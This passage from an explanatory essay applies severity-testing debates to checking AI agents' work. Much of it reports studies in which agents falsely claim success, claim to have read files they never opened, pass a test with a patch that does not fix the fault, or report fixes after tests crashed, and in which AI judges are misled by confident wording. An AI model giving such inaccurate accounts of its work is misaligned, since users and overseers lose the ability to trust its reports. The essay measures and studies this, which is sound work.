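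Mayo responds that scientists care instead about how well a test has probed a claim. That alone only restates the disagreement, but Dethier strengthens it with a lottery example. Someone who holds one of 10,000 tickets can be 99.99% sure that it will lose. Many philosophers still deny that the holder knows this, because the holder would believe it just as firmly if the ticket were the winner. On this view, knowledge has to track the truth, and error probabilities measure how well a method does that.

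Suppose an airline's agent completes 99.9% of refunds. A manager who closes every case without looking will be right 999 times in 1,000, but will never find the one customer who didn't get paid. A check that finds that customer gives the airline information that the 99.9% figure doesn't, even though it barely changes the average probability that the refund in a closed case was completed.

Dethier concludes that Achinstein's side assumes, without argument, that posterior probabilities are what matters. This conclusion is modest, since Dethier describes error probabilities as measuring something necessary but not sufficient for knowledge. Many of the same philosophers would say that knowledge also requires a high posterior, which the weaker agent's pass lacks.

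### Isaac and the town he comes from

Mayo also tries to use base-rate examples against her critics. In *Comedy Hour at the Bayesian (Epistemology) Retreat*, a post on her blog, a student named Isaac gets very high scores on a set of college-readiness tests. A ready student would almost certainly score that high, and an unready student would do so 5% of the time. Isaac comes from Fewready Town, where one student in 1,000 is ready. If the prior probability that he is ready is 0.001, the posterior is only about 2%. On Achinstein's view, his scores are therefore no good reason to believe that he is ready.

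Mayo thinks the mistake lies in the prior. The figure of 0.001 is how often a student drawn at random from the town is ready, and she denies that Isaac, once drawn, has a 0.001 probability of being ready. She calls the step from the town to Isaac "fallacious probabilistic instantiation". Achinstein grants that it would be a fallacy if the probabilities were frequencies. But his probabilities are epistemic, which means they measure how strongly someone with certain information should believe a claim. If the only information is that Isaac was drawn at random from the town, he thinks 0.001 is correct.

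Mayo then argues that Achinstein's method has unacceptable consequences. Whether Isaac scores high or low, the conclusion is that he is probably not ready, so he had no chance to show that he was. And the same scores would count as strong evidence of readiness if he came from Fewdeficient Town, where most students are ready. In her 1997 version of the example, a student called Mary moves from a disadvantaged area to a suburb where half the students are ready. Her passing grade then indicates that she is ready, although before the move it indicated that she wasn't.

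The complaint that Isaac has no chance holds only if there is no further evidence. His scores multiply the odds that he is ready by 20, which raises the probability from 0.1% to about 2%. A second independent set of tests of the same quality would raise it to 29%, and a third to 89%. A Bayesian can therefore say that Isaac needs more evidence, though a student from the suburb would not.

Whether that is acceptable depends partly on fairness, and one reader of the blog post suggested that the whole question was moral rather than epistemic. Dethier adds that a long history of segregation in the United States has made where people live a good proxy for their race, so a prior based on a student's town can bring discrimination into the calculation. Dethier still judges Mayo's argument indecisive. It should appeal to people who see statistics as a kind of engineering and want the right tool for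 each messy case. But committed Bayesians, who see statistics more as a kind of logic, will reply that bad inputs produce bad outputs in any logic.

The example is much less persuasive when applied to a refund, because it isn't obviously unfair to the agent for an airline to judge its work by its record. The remaining questions are whether the record is accurate and whether it applies to this run.

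### When a run is a draw from a known population

The two camps disagree less on that question than they appear to. In a 1997 passage that Dethier quotes, Mayo wrote that if a prior based on real frequencies is available, "the error statistician can use it too". In her blog post, she says the same about a student drawn at random from a town, although she finds it an odd way to talk about evidence. So if someone picks one of the weaker agent's passes at random from the log, both camps can agree that there is a 35% probability that the task is done.

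Agent runs can fit the medical screening model better than scientific hypotheses do. Mayo and Morey (2017), in *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, object to reformers who treat significance tests like medical screening and assign a base rate to true null hypotheses. Nobody has a list of all null hypotheses with the true ones marked. But an airline that logs its agent's runs can estimate the base rate of completed tasks by drawing 200 runs at random, having people inspect the reservations and payments, and counting how many tasks were done.

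The customer waiting for $686 is a harder case. Spanos distinguishes a patient drawn at random from one who asked for the test, and says that the population's figures don't properly describe the patient who asked. If the customer has phoned to say the money never arrived, the run is no longer a random draw, and the base rate among runs that lead to such calls may be far below 70%.

Even without a complaint, the airline has to decide which runs to count. Suppose two thirds of the stronger agent's tasks are simple seat changes, of which it completes 90%, and the rest are refunds, of which it completes 30%, giving the overall rate of 70%. If the check behaves the same way on both, a seat change that passes has a 98% probability of having been done, and a refund that passes has a 67% probability. The overall figure of 92% is correct for a pass drawn at random from the whole log, but it is much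 too high for a refund.

A measured base rate also can't come from the agent's own success reports, since their accuracy is in doubt. An airline that knows how often the check passes finished and unfinished tasks can calculate the base rate from the overall share of passes. If the check passes 95% of finished tasks, 20% of unfinished tasks and 72.5% of all runs, the base rate is (0.725 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20), or 70%. This works only while the first two rates hold for the current mix of tasks and failures.

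An agent's probability of success is also easier to estimate than Isaac's probability of being ready, because people can run the agent again. Mayo allows that Isaac might have a real probability of being ready, one that depends on his genes and environment, but says she has no idea how to compute it. In a simulated airline, an evaluator can give the agent the same request 100 times, resetting the database each time, and count the successes. If the agent succeeds 30 times, 30% is a reasonable base rate for that agent on that request. A real airline can't replay a conversation with a customer so exactly, and the rate may change with the next version of the model.

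Even an error statistician may therefore use a base rate for the claim "this agent finished this task", provided that the run is a random draw from a group of similar runs that somebody has audited. Without an audit, the base rate is a guess, and a range shows that uncertainty better than a single number. For the example check, base rates between 30% and 90% give a probability of 67% to 98% that a passing task is done.

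### A Bayesian account of severity

Van Dongen and colleagues accept that severity matters but deny that valuing it requires accepting Mayo's approach. They criticize her measure using her own example of a water plant whose cooling system leaks warm water into the ecosystem. The water normally averages 150°F, an average of 153°F would be an emergency, and 100 measurements average 152°F with a standard error of 1°F. The claim that the true mean is above 153°F has a severity of only 0.16. They point out that the severity would be the same if the water normally averaged 100°F, even though a reading of 152°F would then obviously call for action.

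Mayo replies that a reading some 50 standard errors above normal would first make people suspect the thermometer, and that rejecting 100°F is no evidence for 153°F in particular. Her argument is the stronger one. The plant's operators may well need to act on a reading of 152°F because a mistake would be so harmful, but they can do so without believing that the water has reached 153°F.

In their own account, van Dongen and colleagues attribute severity to the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment. They prefer hypotheses that make specific predictions. "It will rain in Turin on three days next month" can come true in 4,060 ways in a 30-day month. A forecast that names the three days can come true in only one way, so it is far more impressive if it succeeds. They also want the competing hypotheses to predict different results. To measure how informative a test is likely to be,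 they take the logarithm of the Bayes factor for each possible result, ignore its sign, and average over the results. With natural logarithms and even prior odds, the example check scores about 2.1 and the text search about 0.09.

Under their Bayesian rule, there is evidence for a claim if the Bayes factor exceeds some threshold and the test had a low probability of producing misleading evidence for the claim. They illustrate the second requirement with an experiment that compares two groups of 36 people. If a moderate effect exists, the experiment has a 9.6% chance of producing evidence against the effect and is usually inconclusive. They don't count it as a severe test. With 190 people in each group, the chance of misleading evidence falls to 0.2%.

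Mayo sees two problems with the rule. It calculates the probability of misleading evidence by assuming that one chosen competitor is true, whereas severity requires assuming that the claim is false, in whatever way. The rule also seems to conflict with van Dongen and colleagues' own statement that, once the data are in, the Bayes factor is the same however severe the test was. A researcher who keeps collecting data until the result looks significant is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually, but that plan doesn't change the Bayes factor. Mayo concludes that severity as van Dongen and colleagues define it can affect the planning of a study but not the assessment of its results, and recommends publishing a severity figure alongside any Bayes factor.

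For a single pass/fail check, most of this disagreement disappears. "Done" and "not done" cover every possibility, so the probability of a misleading pass is the false pass rate, which both accounts require. They also lead to the same conclusion about the example check. Its Bayes factor of 4.75 is moderate evidence, but its false pass rate is 20%, about twice the rate that van Dongen and colleagues found too high in their small experiment.

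The dispute comes back when somebody selects which results to report. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 independent checks like this one on unfinished work and reports only one that passed. The chance that at least one would pass is about 99%, so Mayo would say that the reported pass has almost no severity. A Bayesian who sees all 20 results will usually find that most checks failed and reach the same conclusion. One who sees only the pass, and treats it as the only check, will be misled.

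### Which number answers which question

An airline deciding whether to close a case needs the probability that the task is done. Suppose a manual review costs $5 and wrongly closing a case costs $50. If the airline closes the stronger agent's passing cases without review, it loses about $4 per case on average, so reviewing them isn't worth the money. For the weaker agent the loss is about $33 per case, so the airline should review every one. Severity can't guide this decision, because it is 80% for both agents. Howson and Achinstein are right about decisions of this kind.

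An airline that is choosing a check, or looking for the few failures of a good agent, needs to know how often the check catches a missing refund. At a base rate of 99%, the probability that a refund exists is still 99% after it passes the text search, because the search finds almost none of the missing refunds. Mayo is right that a high probability can hide the lack of any real test.

| Question | Number | Value for the example check |
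|---|---|---|
| How often does the check catch unfinished work? | Severity | 80% for both agents |
| How much should a pass change the odds that the task is done? | Likelihood ratio | 4.75 for both agents |
| How likely is it that this passing task is done? | P(done given a pass) | 92% for the stronger agent, 35% for the weaker |

Anyone who publishes results for a check should give its pass rates for both finished and unfinished work, so that readers can combine them with the base rate for their own agent. If the publisher gives only the 92% pass rate for finished work, a reader whose agent finishes one task in ten may believe nearly every pass, even though about two out of three are false.

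## How much an agent's own word is worth

An agent's success report is a check, and for many users it is the only one they see. The check passes if the agent says the task is done. To measure the check's severity, one has to count how many failed runs the agent reports as failures.

### Success reports on failed tasks

Advani's June 2026 study makes this count on two benchmarks. The τ²-bench part covers 9,876 customer-service conversations by eight families of models, 1,730 of which the benchmark scored as failures. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" counted as asserting success, and phrases such as "I'm unable to" counted as admitting failure. By this rule, agents asserted success in 616 cases and admitted failure in 753. The other 361 were ambiguous because the message matched both kinds of phrase or neither. A manual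 check of 200 clear cases agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of them.

On AppWorld the agent reports through a status field, so the wording doesn't matter. Advani found 1,879 failed runs in which this field was informative, and in 1,425 of them the agent had written "success".

Advani doesn't calculate severity, but it follows from the counts once one decides how to treat the unclear runs:

| Failed runs counted | Reported as done | Severity of the report |
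|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, ambiguous messages treated as no claim | 616 of 1,730 | 64% |
| τ²-bench, ambiguous messages left out | 616 of 1,369 | 55% |
| τ²-bench, ambiguous messages treated as claims | 977 of 1,730 | 44% |
| AppWorld, runs with a status | 1,425 of 1,879 | 24% |
| AppWorld, runs without a status added | 1,425 of 2,921 | 51% |

The last row adds 1,042 runs in which the agent stopped partway and wrote nothing. Treating an empty field as a warning is a much better test than looking only at the runs with a status. Even so, none of these figures is close to the 98% for the airline's payment lookup.

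The AppWorld counts also imply that whenever these agents finished a task and wrote a status, they wrote "success". Among runs with a status, "success" is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely when the task was finished as when it wasn't, so the report hardly changes the odds that the task was finished.

Admissions of failure are far more reliable. All 454 "fail" statuses came from tasks that had failed. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, shows the same pattern on a small scale. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion conflicted with the record, while all nine unsupported reports claimed completion. In one of the nine, the model GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run.

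Two of the four agent designs in the AppWorld data wrote a status in 2,602 runs, and it was "success" every time. Advani left them out of the count because a field that never varies can't show how an agent assessed its own work. As tests, these reports have zero severity, because any status the agents wrote would be "success" whether or not the task was done. The agents left the field empty in another 2,078 runs, so the only information is in whether they filled it in.

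The AppWorld agents ran on models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4-Turbo and LLaMA-3. The τ²-bench models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, came out in late 2025 and early 2026. Both sets are now out of date, and even models of the same age differ widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.2 asserted success in 13% of its failed τ²-bench runs, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. If ambiguous messages count as no claim, the severity of their reports is 87% and 21%, respectively. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that this reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

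How often agents falsely claim success also depends on the task. In AppWorld, agents claimed success in 94.5% of failed runs on the music app and 65.2% on the shopping app. They also claimed it more often when they failed easy tasks (88.2%) than when they failed the hardest ones (70.1%).

Even the wording of the instructions can change how often an agent falsely reports completion. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on tasks that included unreadable files and unavailable sources. With strong instructions to finish and not give up, Qwen3-8B falsely reported completion in 80.9% of its runs, compared with 33.1% when instructed to report its limitations. The same change lowered Gemma3-12B's rate from 57.9% to 37.7%. A severity figure therefore applies to an agent with particular instructions on a particular mix of tasks, and someone who changes the prompt needs to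 measure it again.

Agents also differ in how often they report success after achieving it. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) put models in simulated houses and scored the state of the house separately from the agent's final report. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, each reached the right state in about 40% of episodes. In those episodes, Doubao correctly reported success about nine times in ten. InternVL did so less than half the time, often because it kept acting until it ran out of steps. An evaluator who knew only how often each model reached the right state would have missed this difference.

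### Claims to have read every file

Newer models have the same problem when asked to review a large set of files. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a benchmark of five review jobs, such as auditing a billing service's code or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The tools work, the files fit within each model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), and the prompts put no pressure on the agent. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three jobs, for 1,140 runs in total.

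A program checked each trajectory for the files whose contents had reached the agent. It counted a file as touched if the agent had seen even one line that appears in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, the agent left at least one file untouched in 774 runs. An AI judge, which had the list of untouched files, classified what the agent told the user. In 409 of these runs the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, in 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted that it hadn't read everything.

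Whether silence counts as a pass makes a large difference to the severity of these reports. Here are the totals with five of the models:

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed full coverage | Silent | Admitted the gap | Severity if only a claim is a pass | Severity if silence is a pass too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 90% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 41% | 41% |
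| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 44% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 26% | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 26% | 18% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 409 | 213 | 152 | 47% | 20% |

Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, compared with 73.7% for Qwen3.8-27B. But in most of its other incomplete runs, its report didn't disclose that the review was incomplete, which would have misled a user who assumes a review is complete unless the report says otherwise. Busy people probably read reports this way, so the last column better reflects how reliable the reports are for them.

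The lenient rule makes the agents look better than they were. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines, but claiming a thorough review in one of those runs did not count as overclaiming. But Smyth and colleagues made the jobs large and spread out partly because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so their rates apply to long, tedious reviews and would be too pessimistic for a request to check three files.

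The false claims went along with worse reviews. Each job contained between one and four planted faults, and the agents' reports missed them at these rates:

| What the agent did | Planted faults missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left a gap and didn't mention it | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Left a gap and claimed full coverage | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Left a gap and admitted it | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

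Agents reported 83.2% of the faults whose evidence they had fully read and 1.8% of the others, so whether an agent misses a fault depends on how much it reads, not on whether it overclaims. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most, but their users knew that somebody still had to check the rest. Users who got a false claim of full coverage had no such warning, though those reviews had missed more than half of the planted faults.

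Having more agents do the reading only partly helps. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required the main agent to delegate parts of the review to other agents. More runs then accessed every file, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. A main agent that delegates relies on other agents' success reports, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

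### Reports from real coding work

In a November 2026 study, Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents for ordinary work. They compared the claims in each report with the record of what the agent had done, and called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or didn't support all of it. At least one claim was unfaithful in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more were in 100. The accuracy figures they publish for their detector imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims they tested it on, about one in five, were unfaithful.

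The 37.24% is a share of all reports, including reports on finished work that get some detail wrong. It isn't a false pass rate, because the study doesn't count the unfinished tasks. It does show that developers who read agents' reports closely will often find a false or unsupported statement.

To find out what kinds of error occur, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some fit more than one of the four categories:

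- Overstated task success (69.3%). An agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it alone with a stand-in for the real program. It told the user that startup would work, and the user's next attempt hung. The wrong-branch pull request belongs here too.
- Misreported observations (13.3%). An agent reported that the number of pending to-do items had gone from 6 to 14, when it had added four and there were 10.
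- Faulty technical explanations (12.4%). An agent stated as fact that one audio component was causing silence, although its observations didn't single that component out.
- Misattributed evidence (8.3%). An agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the previous version.

These shares cover only errors that somebody noticed, so an error that is hard to notice, such as a health check on the wrong version, could be more common than the 8.3% figure indicates. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with each error they noticed.

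### When a second reader adds severity

The obvious remedy for an unreliable report is to get a second opinion. Suppose that two checks each pass 20% of unfinished tasks, and that somebody accepts a task only if both pass. It is tempting to multiply 0.2 by 0.2 and conclude that only 4% of unfinished tasks will get through, for a severity of 96%. The correct formula is:

P(both pass | not done) = P(first passes | not done) × P(second passes | not done and first passed)

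The last term equals 0.2 only if the two checks err independently on unfinished tasks. If both respond to the same misleading cue, they may pass exactly the same unfinished tasks. The last term is then 1, and the combined false pass rate stays at 20% because the second check catches no unfinished tasks that the first missed.

Most pairs of checks are neither independent nor perfectly correlated. If φ is the correlation between their errors on unfinished tasks, the combined false pass rate in this example is 0.04 + 0.16φ. A correlation of 0.39 gives about 10%, two and a half times the rate for independent checks. The rate can also fall below 4% if the checks tend to miss different errors. For example, a lookup that compares only the amount of a refund misses refunds to the wrong card, but adding a lookup that compares only the card catches those as well as refunds of the wrong amount.

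When the first check is the agent's own success report, the second reader should be judged on false successes rather than on failures in general, because false successes are the failures the report missed. On the 1,369 clear failures in τ²-bench, a reader that simply believed the agent's closing message would fail the 753 where the agent admits failure and pass the 616 where it claims success. Its measured severity would be 55%, and multiplying its false pass rate by the report's would give an expected combined severity of about 80%. The real figure would still be 55%, because this reader passes every false success.

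Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far AI judges are from being independent. Nine models from seven families each classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

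The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent votes, *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. Nine judges come to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much, as the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families.

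Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, and some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that the human majority rejected. But the effective number of votes rose only to 2.7 on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. The models also weren't judging agents, so 0.39 can't be applied to a panel that reviews refunds. It is still a good reason to measure how often several AI judges miss the same failures before multiplying their false pass rates.

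### Judges that follow the wording

Advani tested whether AI judges could detect false successes on τ²-bench. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 295 conversations and gave a verdict on each, along with a confidence level. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

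The best result was 0.64. Advani tried asking the judge for a turn-by-turn analysis, telling it in a checklist to look at the tool results, and giving it the full task specification. No judge scored above 0.65 with any of these changes.

Confident wording seems to be a large part of the reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated conversations with success language 0.27 to 0.36 closer to "completed" than conversations with failure language, regardless of the actual outcome. Such a judge relies on the same cue as a user who trusts the closing message, so it adds little severity where the user needs it. But wording can't be the full explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 still judged badly when the closing message was removed. The score of 0.64 was its result without the message, up from 0.58 with it.

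Two of Advani's other results need more caution. On AppWorld the best judge scored 0.54, but that test compared false successes with honest failures. The agent had failed in both groups, so a perfect judge of whether tasks were completed would also score about 0.5. Advani also reports that one of the simple classifiers trained on word frequencies caught 72% of false successes when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, while the best judge caught 13%. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of conversations could catch only about 22% of the false successes.

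The AUROC scores are a fairer comparison, and the classifier still scores higher, with 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. But it depends heavily on vocabulary. When Advani trained classifiers on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the scores fell to 0.70 or below.

AI judges do better in some other settings. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 judges on agents that operate phone apps. On four sets of runs, a judge chosen for its results on other benchmarks was right 86% to 92% of the time. Accuracy combines finished and unfinished tasks, so it doesn't measure severity. In Xu and colleagues' tests, judges had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.84. More evidence didn't always help in those tests. On one agent's runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.79 when it saw only the final answer and 0.72 when it saw the whole trajectory.

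A judge with tools to inspect the finished work can still be swayed by suggestion. *Grounded but Not Immune* found that one false note about an expert's verdict could overturn up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get a guaranteed error rate from a judge whose scores are imperfect. The judge scores a set of runs with known outcomes, and those scores are used to set the cutoff for flagging a new run. As presented, the guarantee limits false alarms on good work, but a severe test needs to limit missed failures, which the paper notes a user can do by swapping the two hypotheses. By the paper's formula, someone who wants 95% confidence that no more than 5% of failures will pass then needs at least 59 known failures. The guarantee holds only if new failures resemble the known ones, and a poor judge will meet it by failing much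 good work.

### Checking each claim against the record

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which breaks a report into separate claims and looks in the trajectory for the evidence behind each one. It uses GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the four categories of error. For comparison, they gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

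FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1 and the plain request scored 80.42%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases caught, and macro-F1 averages it over faithful and unfaithful claims. Severity is easier to interpret here. A claim passes if the reader raises no alarm:

| Reader | Unfaithful claims passed | Severity | Faithful claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
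| FaithDetector | 13% | 87% | 98% |
| Plain request | 40% | 60% | 96% |

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this and the plain request did not, even though both had access to the code, so the difference came from how each method used it.

Whether AI judges read the message or the record does not fully explain why some fail and others succeed. Advani's judges had the record too, and the checklist included an instruction to use it. They were also older models answering a broader question, whether the entire task was done. Part of FaithDetector's advantage over them may come from the newer model, since GPT-6 Astra already caught 60% of unfaithful claims with the plain request.

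The design has a clear advantage in principle, because a reader that must find the refund in a tool result is less likely to be misled by a confident tone, as the user was. It is still limited to what the trajectory contains. If the agent deployed a fix and every tool returned a success message, the claim that the fix is live will count as faithful even if the server later dropped it. Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would make the measured severity too high.

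### When the customer can see the result

A second party who can check the actual state doesn't need to rely on the agent's message or trajectory. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, where the customer can see whether the phone works, the agent falsely reported success in 15 of the 442 failed runs, about 3%, compared with 45% in the airline domain and 47% in retail. The agent admitted failure in 79% of the failed telecom runs.

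The customer could bring this about. If an agent announces that mobile data is working again, the customer may say straight away that it isn't, and the agent then has to keep trying or give up openly. Any error by the customer would have little to do with the agent's tone, and a second check needs that independence.

But Advani presents this as a hypothesis, and the data can't test it, because only one domain gives the customer this ability and that domain differs from the others in many other respects. Telecom tasks involve fixing a device, while airline and retail tasks mostly involve changing records, and a device that can't be fixed may lead more naturally to a handover to human staff. Advani's phrases for detecting success claims also suit refunds and bookings better than working phones. This mismatch can't explain the whole gap, because even if every ambiguous telecom message were a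 false success, the rate would be only about 21%.

To isolate the cause, someone would have to run the same telecom tasks twice, once with a customer who can see the phone's status and once with a customer who can't, and compare how often the agent falsely reports success.

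## Which claim a passing check has tested

When a telecom customer sees that mobile data works again, that is good evidence that the fault is gone, but no evidence about whether the agent also moved them to a more expensive plan. Severity depends on the claim, so one passing check can test a narrow claim severely and a broader one hardly at all.

### A ladder of claims

When a coding agent reports that the tests passed, a reader might conclude any of five things. Here they are from narrowest to broadest, each with a way for the conclusion to be false even though the report looks fine:

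| Claim | How it could still be false |
|---|---|
| The command ran | A script prints "no failures" although the test program never started |
| The tests passed | The log comes from an earlier version of the code |
| The reported fault is gone | Something other than a repair satisfied the test |
| Nothing else broke | No test covers the part that broke |
| The work is acceptable to those who asked for it | The code works but is a mess, or is on the wrong branch |

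The order is only rough, since an agent that changes nothing breaks nothing but also doesn't fix the fault. But a pass is usually weaker evidence for claims further down the table, because those claims can be false in more ways that the check can't detect.

### The Django flush repair

Gao traces one repair that passed its test without fixing the fault. The fault was in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's command-line tools send their messages through a wrapper, which passes the text to an underlying output such as a terminal. Programs often hold text in memory and send it in batches, and "flushing" sends any waiting text immediately. A command that prints "Working..." before a long job needs to flush, or the user may see nothing until the job ends. In the faulty version of Django, calling flush on the wrapper did nothing.

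The official test replaces the underlying output with a stand-in that records what happens to it. The test then goes through four steps:

1. Write "Working..." to the wrapper.
2. Call flush on the wrapper.
3. Write "OK" to the wrapper.
4. Check that the stand-in has recorded a flush.

On the faulty code, no flush reaches the stand-in, so the test fails. A correct repair makes step 2 pass the flush along, so the test passes.

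An agent running Qwen3-Coder-30B left the wrapper's flush as it was and made the wrapper flush on every write. Steps 1 and 3 now each trigger a flush. Step 2 still does nothing, but the test passes because step 4 finds a recorded flush. The patch also passed the other official tests that Gao had selected in advance, and the agent reported the issue as fixed.

Gao's follow-up test clears the stand-in's record after the first write, then calls flush and looks for a new entry. Another test uses an output that accepts text but has no flush function, which Django had always supported. The results separate the patches:

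| Version | Official test | Flushes caused by step 2 | Follow-up with the record cleared | Output with no flush function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty original | Fail | 0 | Fail | Works |
| Official repair | Pass | 1 | Pass | Works |
| Qwen's patch | Pass | 0 | Fail | Raises an error |
| Patches by another model, Devstral | Pass | 1 | Pass | Works |

The official test severely tests the claim that some flush now reaches the output, because it would have failed if none did. How severely it tests the claim that calling flush works depends on how that claim might be false. The test always catches code that never flushes but always misses code that flushes at the wrong time. This test alone can't distinguish Qwen's patch from Devstral's, because both change its result from fail to pass.

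Qwen's patch does show the user "Working..." at once, but only when the text goes through the wrapper's write function, which now flushes every write. When Gao wrote directly to the underlying output and then called flush on the wrapper, the flush had no effect. The patch also causes an error on outputs without a flush function, which is harder to defend because those outputs worked before the patch.

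The official test was weak even on correct repairs, which still passed after Gao deleted step 2 from it. Python flushes an output stream when it disposes of the stream, and that last flush was enough for step 4. When Gao kept the wrapper in memory so that Python didn't dispose of it, the shortened test failed. So even when a correct repair passes the official test, that doesn't establish that the explicit call caused the pass.

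This example involves one issue and one faulty patch, which Qwen produced twice. Gao's study covers 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks with two fairly small models, and Gao picked tasks likely to involve this kind of problem. This evidence shows how a pass can mislead, but not how often that happens.

### Whether anything else broke

A test for the reported fault may not test the claim that nothing else broke. In another Django task, Qwen corrected how records sort by an inherited primary key, the field that identifies each record, and all six final checks passed. But the edit had also deleted a line that Django needs when it sorts records by a related record's own ordering, so those records now came out in the wrong order. Django's existing tests caught the regression when Gao ran them. Restoring the deleted line fixed the ordering but brought the original fault back.

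Both models made a similar mistake in pytest, a testing tool for Python. They changed a lookup for warnings so that it accepted only the exact category and not its subcategories, as it had before. The change passed the two tests that the agents could see but failed pytest's existing tests. In both cases, the easiest way to get a more severe test of the claim that nothing else broke was to run tests that already existed.

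That doesn't always work. Gao also experimented with json-c, a library for handling data in the JSON format. Its lookup function decoded certain keys before using them, but its functions for setting and deleting entries didn't. Gao built versions that corrected one function, the other, or both:

| Version | Setting an entry | Deleting an entry | The library's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 of 144 cases correct | 4 of 12 | 28 of 28 |
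| Setting corrected | 144 of 144 | 4 of 12 | 28 of 28 |
| Deleting corrected | 36 of 144 | 12 of 12 | 28 of 28 |
| Both corrected | 144 of 144 | 12 of 12 | 28 of 28 |

The library's own tests have zero severity against these faults, because a full pass would be equally likely whether an agent had repaired both functions or done nothing.

### Checks that never reach their target

Sometimes "the command ran" means only that it started. A test program often has to load the code it tests, and the agent may have just broken that code. In one Django task, Devstral edited the function that launches commands and used a name that the file never imports. The test program calls that function while starting up, so it crashed before reaching either of the two test suites that the task named. The results of both were unknown, but Devstral reported the problem as fixed. Three attempts by Qwen on the same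 issue also crashed the test program, but Qwen didn't claim success in those.

To see what the tests would have found, Gao put the original function back during startup only, then restored the agent's version before the tests began. Both tests now ran, and both failed for all four attempts. A pass would have needed more caution, because this arrangement can miss faults that affect only startup. Gao built an artificial fault of this kind, and code with that fault passes the tests even though it can't start normally.

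In a pytest task, Qwen deleted the return value of a function next to the one it was supposed to fix. Pytest uses that function when it starts, so all four final checks came back unknown. With the return value restored, the check for the reported fault, the most important of the four, failed and the other three passed. Recording all four unknowns as passes would have hidden that failure, and recording them as fails would have been wrong for the other three.

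Treating an unknown as a pass is the more dangerous mistake, and it is easy to build into a script. Gao examined a helper script for coding agents that runs JavaScript tests through the program npm. When Gao removed npm, the script could finish with "all tests clean" without running any tests.

Suppose an airline has 100 conversations in which the refund is missing, and its payment lookup fails 88 of them, passes 2 and times out on 10. If the airline's script counts everything except a fail as a pass, 12 of the 100 pass and the severity is 88%. If the script requires an actual pass from the lookup, only 2 pass and the severity is 98%, but the airline then has to check the 10 timeouts some other way.

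### Whether the people who asked would accept the work

In March 2026, METR published a study of the broadest claim on the ladder. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, each with tests for checking whether an agent has resolved it. METR recruited four maintainers (people who decide which changes go into a project) from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 pull requests by AI agents and say whether they would merge each one. Most of these had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each pull request.

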